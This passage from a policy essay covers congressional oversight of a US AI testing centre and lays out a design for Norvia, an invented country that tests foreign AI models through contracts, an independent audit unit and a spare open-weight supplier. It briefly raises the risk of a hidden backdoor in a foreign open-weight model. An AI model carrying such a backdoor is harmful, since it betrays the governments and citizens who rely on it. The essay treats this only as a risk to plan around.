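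Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) counted 237 seats for the Democrats on 11 November, with 51 undecided. Even with all 51, they would have 288, so they can't override a veto without Republican votes.

More money and a legal basis for the centre are the most likely changes. The bill has a Republican sponsor and no opponents in committee, and FedScoop reports that Trump's science adviser supports giving the centre more resources. A director whom the White House couldn't remove is much less likely, because Trump would have to give up some of his own control.

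From January, Democrats can investigate without anyone else's approval. Their committees will be able to demand the secret testing framework, the names of the trusted partners and the June instruction to stop publishing. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. This is only a request for now, but Democratic committees will soon be able to subpoena the companies.

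### A design for a country that buys foreign models

Norvia, an invented country of 15 million people, has no frontier developer. Its government uses American models to translate documents, answer questions about pensions and defend its networks. It can afford €20 million a year for an evaluation unit, which it divides as follows:

| Purpose | € million a year |
|---|---|
| 50 staff at €150,000 each, including overheads | 7.5 |
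| Computing and secure rooms | 6 |
| Outside assessors | 3 |
| Audits of the government's own AI | 2 |
| Reserve for incidents | 1.5 |

One option is to put the unit that tests AI models in the national audit office, which answers to parliament, and give it a five-year budget. Because the government usually controls the majority in a parliamentary system, a committee with an opposition chair would have to approve the unit's director, who would serve one seven-year term. Parliament would also approve a public standard for models used in sensitive services. The unit would apply that standard, and the intelligence service could add classified tests, which a judge with security clearance would review. The ministry that buys AI and seeks investors would have no vote on the results.

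Norvia can't expect to see models before their release, since even Britain briefly lost that access. Instead, it uses its contracts as a customer to require suppliers to allow 30 days of testing before the government adopts a new version, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and keep the old version running for six months. It buys jointly with several neighbours because a large order makes these terms easier to get. It relies on allied units to test for hacking and weapons knowledge, and focuses its own testing on its language and public services, which no foreign unit is likely to test.

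Suppose Larkfield updates the model behind Norvia's pension letters. The unit finds that the update raises the share of letters with mistakes from 1% to 4%. The pension office sends 10,000 letters a day, so the update would add 300 faulty ones. The unit picks an outside assessor by lot from an accredited list, and the assessor confirms the result. The office keeps the old version while Larkfield works on a repair. The unit publishes the finding within 60 days. A minister can delay publication of part of a report for another 90 days, but must give the opposition-led committee written reasons. He can also overrule the unit and adopt the update, if he publishes his reasons.

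The same law also applies to government agencies that use AI. Every agency must register its AI systems, and security agencies use a closed register that the judge and an inspector can read. No agency may screen the whole population without a warrant. Staff who come from a developer can't test its models for two years. For one year after leaving, staff can't join a developer whose models they have tested, and they receive full pay for six months of that year.

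Norvia has to accept several disadvantages in return. If Larkfield releases a version every 60 days and each test takes 30, most offices will be one version behind half the time. That is tolerable for pension letters but could be dangerous for network defence, so the cyber team may use new models immediately on isolated machines. As a result, the team with the most powerful models uses them with the least prior testing.

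Norvia also has to pay for a second supplier, or its threat to stop using Larkfield's model won't be credible. If the second supplier is American too, a single order from Washington could cut off both. Norvia therefore keeps a model with published weights on its own servers. The best such model may be Chinese and several months behind the leading models, and the unit can't rule out a hidden backdoor. Norvia would use it only to keep essential services running.

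Finally, Norvia could change its law to require every developer to submit models before selling them there. But its market of 15 million people gives it little leverage, and a developer might decide not to release a model there, just as Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only in the United States. Norvia's network defenders would then lack a model that attackers might already have, so Norvia settles for testing most models after release.
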